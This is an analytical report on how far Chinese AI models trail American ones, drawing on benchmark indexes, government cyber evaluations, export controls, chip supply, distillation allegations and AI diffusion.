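Epoch's index covers far more models than CAISI's and goes back to early 2023. It also uses a form of IRT, but gives each benchmark both a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model doesn't have to take every test, because Epoch can estimate its capability from the tests it did take. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them. The zero is again arbitrary, so percentages of Epoch scores are meaningless, as they are for Arena ratings.

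Epoch's points can be converted into time because the best American score has risen fairly steadily. It has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little less than a month of progress. Every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models were seven months behind on average during that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

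A newer figure from Epoch AI is much smaller, mostly because of its method. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* covers January to May 2026, when the leading open-weight models were mostly Chinese, and puts their average deficit at four months, or 8 points. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gain should take about seven months. Epoch compares the deficit to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. To get four months, Epoch looked for the last date on which the best closed model was "not significantly better" than the open one. Two models can be a few points apart and still within each other's error margins, so this rule stops the count early, and four months is best read as a low estimate.

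### Hacking

The gap also varies by subject, and governments care especially about cyberattack. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, the two strongest open-weight candidates at the time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concluded that they were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

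The shorter lag comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which are both four months older. The longer lag comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on a few simulations and does not show whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

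UK AISI also warned against assuming that the narrower gap would last. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, but in April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had brought some of the largest jumps the institute had ever recorded, and no open model had yet matched them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a gap that was no smaller, with GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, 6 to 7 months behind, although Epoch used different tests.

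### Kimi K3 and the two kinds of gap

Kimi K3 is a good example of how these measures relate, because nearly everyone tested it. Moonshot presented it on 16 July 2026 with results from 35 benchmarks. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it came first in a ranking for building web pages.

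In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) pointed out that Moonshot's list had 12 benchmarks for vision and 12 for agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, but none for cyberattack, working with very long texts, or demanding mathematics. On FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics test, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Artificial Analysis's index has a similar tilt, with 58% of its weight on agentic work and short coding problems. A computer can check a model's answers in these areas, so developers can train for them directly, which is why Interconnects expects open models to stay closest to the frontier in coding.

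To assess how far behind Kimi K3 was, scaling01 distinguishes two gaps. The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. We can calculate the first from scores and release dates, but the second is a forecast.

Scaling01 had to use a preliminary score for Kimi K3, but Epoch AI has since published an official score of 157.3. This is between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), released on 5 March. The backward-looking gap was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months. The trend line through the leading American models gives a similar gap, as it passed 157.3 around 10 February, five months before Kimi K3. The score's margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, which widens the range to between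 three and seven months.

Estimating the forward-looking gap requires an assumption about how fast the follower will improve. If the leader is G points ahead, the backward-looking gap is roughly G divided by the leader's past pace, and the forward-looking gap is G divided by the follower's future pace. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. A sudden jump by the leader immediately lengthens the forward-looking gap but leaves the backward-looking one unchanged. Mythos Preview was such a jump, but Kimi K3 would have been five months behind even if Anthropic hadn't built it, because the models that Kimi K3 matches date from February and March.

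For someone deciding how long American companies could wait, the gap that matters is the forward-looking one, the time Chinese models will take to match a new American model. Forecasts of it are fragile, and a small correction to one score took months off this one. From Anthropic's figures, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview, which selected organisations received on 7 April 2026, would score about 161 on Epoch's index. A trend line through the leading Chinese models reached that level in March 2027, eleven months later. Lines for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave just under nine months. But these forecasts used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which was later corrected to 157.3. The corrected score put Chinese developers less than four points short of 161 in July. They gained about 12 points a year between R1 and Kimi K3, and at that pace they would reach 161 in early November, seven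 months after Mythos Preview.

The cyber results looked far worse for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models got in turning 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The leading American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code they chose on the target's machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none. In "The Last Ones", a test of carrying out a multi-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

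A gap of 44 percentage points doesn't necessarily mean a long lag, though. In an earlier round of the same V8 test, CAISI found 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, both from April, and 38% for Opus 4.8, from late May. The two rounds are not exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. Still, Kimi K3's 32% was not very far below a score that counted as strong three months earlier. American models had improved very fast in the meantime.

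Ranks are a poor guide to distance for a similar reason. Two companies that each sell several strong models can push a rival far down a list. Kimi K3's fall to ninth place by mid-September did not mean it had got worse. It was also ninth on Epoch's index at the start of that month, but seven of the eight models above it, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, had been on sale before it appeared.

Performance in practice is harder to measure, and accounts of it differ. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that the model does better on benchmarks than in use and that, corrected for this, it performs about as well as one would expect for its size. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) stress how much has changed since R1, which they believe nobody used for economically valuable work. They consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding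 tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Both accounts can be right, because a model can be worth paying for even if it is behind the frontier.

### Unreleased models and cheap ones

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and companies have better ones in-house. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before anyone else. The best public model on Epoch's index at that time scored 156, about five points below scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, or roughly four months of progress. The staff may not have had the same version that Anthropic later released, but this suggests that public scores can considerably understate the American lead when a company holds back a strong model. American companies also test their models' safety more thoroughly before release, according to scaling01, which might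 hide another month of their lead. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders have no scores for them, so it is hard to say how much the true gap differs from the public one.

Chinese models are cheaper to run. In August, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 at an average cost of $2.34 per task, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, at $0.68 and $0.84, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. UK AISI's comparison shows a larger price gap. At advertised prices, a full-length run of its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

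Chinese models have not always been cheaper for the same quality. In September 2025, CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best at 35% less cost. By April 2026, V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A low price helps most when a user can make many attempts and easily tell when one has worked, as with code that has to pass a test. It helps much less when the model can't do the task at all. This may be the case for Kimi K3 on the 41 V8 tasks, where it never managed to take over a machine.

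### After the American releases of November 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its index between August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 60, and late November, when the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Scores from before and after the change are on different scales, so the lower score is not evidence that Moonshot's models got worse. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, which include one that measures how often a model makes things up. The Chinese deficit grew from three points in August to 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2 in late November, but because the index changed, these figures don't show how much of the American lead is new.

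Sebastian Raschka, an LLM researcher, avoids this problem by scoring every model on one fixed version of the index. According to a summary by HeadTopics, Fable 5.2 had 368 points on 3 December and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. At its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. The same method puts Kimi K3 95 days behind and R1 130 days behind, so by this measure Moonshot has been getting closer.

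Broader measures from the same autumn show a longer lag. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Epoch's October figure for hacking is about the same. On its visual reasoning test, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind. About six months is therefore a fair estimate of the backward-looking gap in general capability, with a shorter gap in everyday coding and a longer one on unfamiliar problems.

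Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap could grow to nine months as Washington tightens its chip rules and American companies make distillation harder. Early evidence for or against this will be hard to interpret, because the backward-looking gap also grows by a day every day that no better Chinese model comes out. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December.

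## How have Chinese developers kept close with fewer chips?

Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than the difference in computing power would suggest. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that in 2025 Elon Musk's AI company trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ or so that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a 33-fold increase takes more than two years, which would put Qwen3-Max more than two years behind Grok 4 in compute.

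Chinese developers may use their compute more efficiently, learn from the leaders' example, train on American models' outputs, obtain American chips despite the export controls, or use Chinese chips. There is evidence for all five, but it is much stronger for some than others.

### What Washington restricts

The October 2022 rules covered AI chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections made them legal to sell in China. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has fast memory.

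The controls also cover chipmaking equipment and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a House committee in April, points out that some restrictions date from Donald Trump's first term. The US government cut off the Chinese company Huawei from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It also stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced machines for printing circuits.

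Since 2025, the US has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip sales to China. It required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and revised part of its policy in January 2026, according to OKdiario's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial*. The Trump administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to a timeline by Preface. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, according to the think tank IFP, and is well behind Nvidia's newest chips.

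Beijing also limits such purchases. According to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, its regulators told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese AI chips. In May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market.

### How large the gap is

The American advantage varies widely with the measure used. In the table below, the investment figures come from Stanford's AI Index and the capital spending from Luong. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) gives the data-centre capacity, and Epoch AI estimated the chip output. The last two rows use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same theoretical arithmetic speed.

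| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Capital spending by major cloud companies, 2025 | at least $350 billion | under $40 billion | about 9 |
| Operating data-centre capacity, 2026 | 56 gigawatts | 24 gigawatts | 2.3 |
| AI chip output, 2026 | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | 26 |
| One of the largest AI sites, November 2026 | about 1.2 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) | 14 |

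The investment figures overstate the gap because they count only private investment in AI companies. They leave out state funds and what companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Google spend from their own earnings. Capital spending includes that company money, and by this measure the US spends only about nine times as much as China. The ratio could be lower still, since Luong also cites a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China. But American spending is rising fast. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years.

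Data-centre capacity understates the US lead in compute because it measures electricity, which China has plenty of. Világgazdaság reports that new Chinese data centres usually take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, and that power in parts of Inner Mongolia costs less than half the Beijing price. But Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same power as the chips in Chinese data centres, so a Chinese site with the same power capacity has about 40% of the compute.

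Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, based on satellite pictures of its cooling equipment and estimates of Huawei's chip sales. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

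China has roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Training one model takes only a small part of that. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Qwen3-Max would have needed about 4,800 of them for three months. Grok 4 would have needed about 160,000, twice what Horinger has. China has enough chips for a run of that size, but they are of many types and belong to rival companies, which also need them for experiments and serving users. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American developer does.

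### Getting more out of each chip

DeepSeek's V3, the model behind R1, shows how far engineering can reduce the need for compute. Like most language models, it consists of many layers, and each layer does two jobs. An attention step lets each token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. The feed-forward steps contain most of the weights. In a conventional model, every token uses all of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer divides them into blocks called experts, and each token goes through three steps:

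1. A small router scores the experts by how useful they are likely to be for this token.
2. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores.
3. It combines their outputs, giving more weight to higher-scoring experts, and passes the result to the next layer.

Most of V3's layers have 256 of these experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one more that every token uses. Each token therefore needs only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹², or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all the parameters would have taken 18 times as many. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model of that size would also have been more capable. The design doesn't save memory, because the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters.

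DeepSeek also reduced the computing resources that attention needs. For each token, a model stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. With V3's dimensions, the standard design would store about 33,000 numbers per token in each layer, but V3 compresses them to 576. Later in 2025, DeepSeek added sparse attention, in which a lightweight first pass selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and the full attention step uses only those. At the end of a 100,000-token document, this removes about 98% of the computation in the full step. Chan notes that Z.ai has adopted the method and that Moonshot has developed its own way to reduce the computing resources needed for long texts.

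DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further on problems with checkable answers. The model attempted each problem several times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. A common alternative trains a second large network to estimate how well the model should do, but using the average makes that network unnecessary.

### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million. After R1 came out in January 2025, many people compared this with the more than $100 million OpenAI had spent on GPT-4. Investors worried that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of market value in one day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

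The figure is the calculated cost of renting H800 chips for the 2.8 million hours of V3's final training, at an assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek's technical report said plainly that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

GPT-4 was also an old point of comparison. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, and developers everywhere had since become more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million in August 2022 would have cost about $9 million by the end of 2024. V3 cost less than that and was better than GPT-4, which was impressive engineering, but much of the apparent saving came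 from progress that American developers were making too.

The investors' conclusion about chips has been wrong so far. The four American companies plan to spend nearly twice as much in 2026 as they did in 2025.

Efficiency is the best documented of the five explanations, because DeepSeek and others publish their methods and outsiders can inspect the weights. But publication also limits how much efficiency can explain, because American developers can read the same papers. Luong says mixture-of-experts designs are now standard in leading models on both sides. A technique that both sides use gets more out of everyone's chips but doesn't change the ratio of effective computing power between the two countries. To stay close through efficiency alone, Chinese developers would have to keep finding improvements that their rivals lack or neglect.

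### The advantage of following

A follower can avoid some of the computing that the leader had to do. When OpenAI presented o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it withheld the details of the method and the model's full chain of reasoning. But it revealed that training a model to reason at length, with rewards for good results, worked very well. Other developers had been exploring similar ideas, and they now knew which one to use their chips on. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1.

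If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, a developer that gets there six months late needs about 40% less. This explains only a small part of a 33-fold difference. The larger saving probably comes from running fewer experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work rather than on the final training of models it released. A company that knows which experiments succeeded can skip many that failed.

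This explanation fits the record well, because the benefit of following shrinks as the follower gets closer and disappears if it takes the lead. Chinese models have repeatedly come within months of the frontier without passing it. But a developer that depended on copying American outputs would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the record which explanation is right. Treating Chinese researchers only as followers would also give them too little credit, since American developers have learned from their published work.

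### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can include the stronger model's grades for the weaker one's work. The technique is common and often legitimate. DeepSeek, for example, used outputs from its own R1 model to improve smaller models. The dispute is about companies that train on the outputs of a competitor's closed model in violation of its terms of use.

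OpenAI raised this suspicion about DeepSeek in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million unauthorised exchanges with Claude in total. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June.

The US government has gone further. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, he said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to Hamit's *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*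 (2026).

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of malicious distillation: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The agencies said this had been happening since "at least late 2024" and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). CyberScoop quotes their boldest claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

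China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was baseless. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. It also accused Washington of double standards, saying that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer AP's questions about the advisory. Moonshot denied the accusations about Kimi K3, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, though Hamit had earlier found no public response.

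Even if every allegation is true, it is hard to say how much distillation helped. The number of exchanges is a poor guide. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 288 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max. But developers use such data mainly after pre-training, when relatively few good examples can change a model's behaviour a lot.

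The evidence from the models themselves is suggestive at best:

- **Identity.** Kimi K3 sometimes says it is Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found this in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Deliberate distillation could cause this, but so could Claude's many answers on the public web, which end up in ordinary training data.
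- **Weak hacking skills.** The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests, so Claude's outputs would contain few examples to learn from. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro was also far behind on abstract puzzles and on translating programs between languages, which no safety filter blocks. Chinese models may simply do worse on whatever their developers did not train for.
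- **Timing.** Some experts doubt that Fable could be the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, Hamit reports, because so little time passed between the two releases. Moonshot could still have used Fable for late training, or older Claude models before that.

Researchers who spoke to the South China Morning Post also said that the Kimi K3 claim lacked evidence (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Chan takes the campaigns seriously but argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese papers contain genuine innovations. Chan's argument is more convincing than the agencies' claim about the core of the strategy, because copied answers do not give a company an efficient architecture or the ability to keep thousands of chips working together. They could still account for a good part of the last few months of catching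 up, particularly in coding and agentic work, which Anthropic says the campaigns targeted.

### American chips in Chinese hands

Chinese companies have also had legal access to some American chips despite export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. Companies that bought chips before the rules changed could keep using them, and they could later buy H20s.

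Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, an advanced chip that the US bars from China, and had used similar hardware in Thailand. ChinaTalk considers smuggled Nvidia chips, along with legal imports such as the H20, an important part of the compute China can use for frontier models.

The largest unknown is how much computing power Chinese companies rent. They can use data centres abroad without importing any chips, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no rule limits how much one customer may rent, even of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Cloud companies don't publish how much their Chinese customers use, and apparently don't tell the US government either.

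These channels could matter a great deal even if they are small next to the American total, because a few thousand good chips in one place are enough to train a model like Qwen3-Max. But Chinese developers clearly don't have all the compute they want. A few days after Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot stopped accepting new users because it lacked the capacity to serve them, according to The Insider.

### Huawei's chips

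Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei. Chan reports that Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023. But current Chinese chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

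Manufacturing limits how many AI chips China can produce. Without ASML's most advanced machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more chips. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production even more. Huawei has coped partly by using slower memory in one version of the Ascend 950 and partly by using foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026, and calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

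Huawei tries to keep up by connecting more chips in each system. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, while a comparable Nvidia system links 72. China can supply the extra electricity this takes, but it is short of chips.

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published unusually detailed evidence of what Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips can do. It said the chips were already processing large numbers of real users' requests to its V4.1 Flash model, and it released the inference code. According to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*, DeepSeek compared them with an unnamed rival chip that the industry takes to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

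| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Typical wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed for one user | 138 tokens a second | 239 tokens a second |
| Revenue per chip per hour | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

The Huawei chip therefore earned about 37% as much as its rival, which may still be good business. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of a high-end Nvidia chip. At those prices, Huawei's chip would earn about three-quarters as much per dollar of hardware. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek did not publish its purchase prices, electricity use or maintenance costs, as Lianhe Zaobao notes in *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*.

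DeepSeek's figures are about running a finished model, which is easier than training one. Training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, so unreliable software and slow connections do more harm. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, which would be a more important milestone than running a model for users.

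Huawei's chips can help frontier training even when they aren't used for it, because each one that runs models for users frees an Nvidia chip for research. But they explain little of how China caught up, since DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips.

### Did the controls work?

The controls have almost certainly slowed Chinese developers to some extent. Moonshot's shortage of capacity is one sign. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI more than chips, so their success depends on what Chinese developers can build and run.

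By that standard the result is mixed. The American lead averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and is still about six, so the controls have not widened it. But the gap might have closed without them. In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year, which did not happen. The commentary also argued that America's real advantage was its total compute. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model for more people, which comparisons of the best models do not measure.

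Supporters of strict controls also worry that without them, the American lead in compute would shrink. Three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. IFP calculated that unrestricted H200 sales could reduce the American lead to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, depending partly on Chinese demand.

Critics reply that the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent, much as Triolo had warned in 2023. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the shift towards Chinese chips and compute-efficient open models, and a possible future in which China is at the centre of AI development. Chan thinks both sides are partly right, because the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. That is the most plausible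 reading, although the longer-term effect is less certain. China set out in 2014 to lead the world in chips by 2030, so it would have spent heavily on them anyway. Chinese chips would also have gained market share without improving, because Nvidia could not sell its best ones.

The H200 licences could help test whether a lack of compute caused the slowdown. If developers that obtain many H200s start improving faster than Chinese rivals that do not, compute was holding them back. If they don't, talent, data or access to the outputs of American models probably matters more. Outsiders would need to know who received the chips and who was renting others abroad, which is a practical reason to make cloud companies identify and report large customers. It would also help if Washington did not tighten its chip rules at the same time as American companies blocked distillation, because if the gap then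 widened, nobody would know which change had caused it.

Huawei will probably have used up its foreign parts by 2027, so its output that year should be a useful test of China's self-reliance. If output keeps growing with Chinese memory, the domestic industry is stronger than Epoch AI expects. Crediting the controls for that growth would also require comparing AI chips with older kinds of chips that Washington mostly did not restrict. Similar growth in both would suggest that Beijing's long-standing plans were responsible, while much faster growth in AI chips would support the critics who say the controls sped up self-reliance.

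## Are the two countries trying to win the same thing?

China's shortage of chips is a severe handicap in building the most capable model, but it matters less in putting AI to use, because most uses don't need the most capable model. Some analysts think the country that uses AI most widely will gain most from it, and that China's leaders think so too. Others expect the country with the best model to win the whole competition once AI can do AI research. They suspect that China has the same goal as the American companies but lacks the chips to pursue it as hard.

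### Why the best model may not decide it

Jeffrey Ding, one of the three writers who doubted China's AI prowess in Foreign Affairs in 2023, studies why some countries gained more than others from past inventions. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), he treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving for a long time and is used in many industries, but its benefits come only as those industries change how they work. Electricity, for example, added much more to productivity once companies had reorganised their factories around it.

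A country could gain more from wide use of AI than from having the best model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best model makes a firm 10% more productive and the runner-up makes it 8% more productive. If 30% of firms in one country use the best model and 60% of firms in the other use the runner-up, output rises by about 3% in the first country and 4.8% in the second.

Ding's main historical case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. It grew faster than Britain and Germany without dominating the major inventions in electricity and chemicals. Ding argues that it did so because it adapted machine tools to almost every industry and spread the manufacture of interchangeable parts.

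Ding thought China was badly placed to repeat this. More than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese share. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had started using data-based predictions to improve their operations. China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and its internet controls made it hard for small firms to use foreign cloud services. Ding accepted that mobile payments and high-speed rail spread quickly in China but regarded them as exceptions.

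Much of this evidence was already old in 2024, and most of it concerns cloud computing and factory software. Newer figures, which Luong collected for the congressional commission, measure AI itself.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption rate, second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| Visits to the top chatbot, December 2025 | 5.7 billion (ChatGPT) | 451 million (DeepSeek) |
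| Visits to the top coding assistant, December 2025 | 304 million (GitHub Copilot) | 1.9 million (Baidu Comate) |
| Visits to the top AI agent, December 2025 | 13.5 million (GenSpark) | 189 million (Nano AI) |

Ding's argument is about how far AI has spread inside each country, and only the adoption rates measure that. They support his argument, although Microsoft, which compiled them, had weaker data for China. They show little about how deeply companies have changed their work. The other rows show how popular each country's products are. American products lead in most categories, but website visits don't include the use of models that companies run on their own servers, where Chinese developers do best.

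### The two loops

Luong gives a reason to expect China to catch up in diffusion, arguing that publishing a model's weights sets off two feedback loops, one in software and one in industry.

In software, a developer publishes a model and others publish adapted versions. The original developer and its rivals learn from these, build better models and attract more users. ByteDance, for instance, adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models into a small video-captioning model, which became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025, when seven of the site's ten most downloaded models were Chinese. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) puts total Qwen downloads at about 700 million. Luong counts over 100,000 models derived from Qwen, and Alibaba's team counts more than 180,000.

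Companies use small, adapted models in factories, warehouses and robots. This produces data that nobody can collect from the web, which companies then use to improve the next model. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong that used data from its cameras to improve quality inspection. The factory reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year. A small inspection model doesn't need the chips that Washington restricts, so Luong argues that export controls barely affect this feedback loop.

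The download figures show that people use Chinese models widely, but not that this use has improved the models. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends nothing back to Alibaba. Alibaba learns only from what others choose to publish, which American developers can also study. Factory data usually stay with the factory, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's good data were "fragmented and scattered".

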